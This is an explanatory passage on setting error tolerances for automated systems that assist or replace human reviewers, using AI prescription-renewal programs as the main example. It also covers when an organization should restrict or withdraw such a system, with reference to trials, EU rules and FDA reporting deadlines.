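### Assisting a person and acting alone

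A system that assists a person can make more errors than one that acts alone, because the person will catch some of them. If the organization can tolerate a rate t of harmful errors, and reviewers catch a share c before they do harm, the system's own error rate can be as high as

t / (1 − c)

The table applies this to a limit of one harmful error in 10,000.

| Share of errors caught in time | Highest error rate for the system |
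|---|---|
| None, because the system acts alone | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 500 |

Princeton University recommends different reliability standards for different uses. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a programmer reviews. An agent that serves customers or manages a database needs high reliability before deployment, and a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures would be unacceptable.

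The formula depends on the share of errors that people catch, which may be much lower than the organization assumes. A doctor who approves hundreds of renewals an hour has little time to check each one. Putting a clinician's name on a prescription doesn't reduce the error rate either. HealthDay reports that every prescription from Nolla's program will carry a clinician's name, even though no clinician writes it.

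The timing of human review also matters. In the second phase of Nolla's trial, a physician reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out. That is probably soon enough for an acne cream, whose likely side effects are redness and peeling. But a patient who should have stopped taking a blood thinner could bleed to death within the week, so for that drug a later review should be assumed to catch no errors in time, and the program has to meet the standard for acting alone.

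The same system may therefore be fit for one role but not the other. A program that makes one dangerous error in 2,000 renewals could draft them for a pharmacist who catches 80% of such errors, but under the same limit it could not send them out on its own. Moving it from the first role to the second requires a new decision and new evidence, even if the software hasn't changed.

### When to restrict or withdraw a system

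Before an organization starts using a system, it should decide what would make it stop. Once the system is in use, people have invested money and reputation in it, and each failure is easy to explain away.

Some events should lead to action after a single case. If the hypothetical prescription program renews a drug for a patient with kidney failure, and the cause could affect other patients, the health service should stop automatic renewals of that drug at once, but it doesn't have to withdraw the whole program. Utah proposed this kind of restriction before any report of serious harm, dropping flecainide while keeping most of the other drugs.

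Other problems show up only in the totals. At 25,000 renewals a quarter, a ceiling of one in 2,000 allows an average of 12.5 dangerous renewals. Chance alone will sometimes produce more, so the health service might withdraw the program if the count reaches 20. A program exactly at the limit would reach 20 in about 3% of quarters, while one with twice the permitted rate would do so in about 87%.

A limit on dangerous renewals works only if someone finds nearly all of them. If doctors check a random 10% of renewals, as in the last phase of Utah's trials, they will find an average of 1.25 dangerous ones a quarter from a program at the limit and 2.5 from one at twice the limit. These numbers are too small to tell the two programs apart with any confidence. The health service would do better to check a larger share of renewals of risky drugs and to look for patients who go to hospital soon after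 a renewal.

Changes in how the system behaves can give an earlier warning. If the program suddenly refers 15% of cases to doctors instead of 28%, something has changed, even if no patient has been harmed. The health service should then return to checking every renewal in advance until new results come in. It should do the same after a software update, a change in the mix of patients or a shortage of reviewers.

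The law requires companies to act in some cases, mostly after harm has occurred. When the EU's high-risk rules take effect, a developer that has reason to think its system breaks them will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Developers will also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. In the United States, device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their product may have caused. Utah's contract with Doctronic lets either side end the trial at any time and for any reason, but doesn't list any result that would require them to end it.

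Withdrawing a system is also realistic only if something can replace it. If a health service no longer employed enough doctors to handle 100,000 prescription renewals a year, switching the program off would leave patients without medicine, so the service might keep using it even if it was faulty. The service therefore needs to keep enough staff, or an agreement with another provider, for as long as it uses the program.
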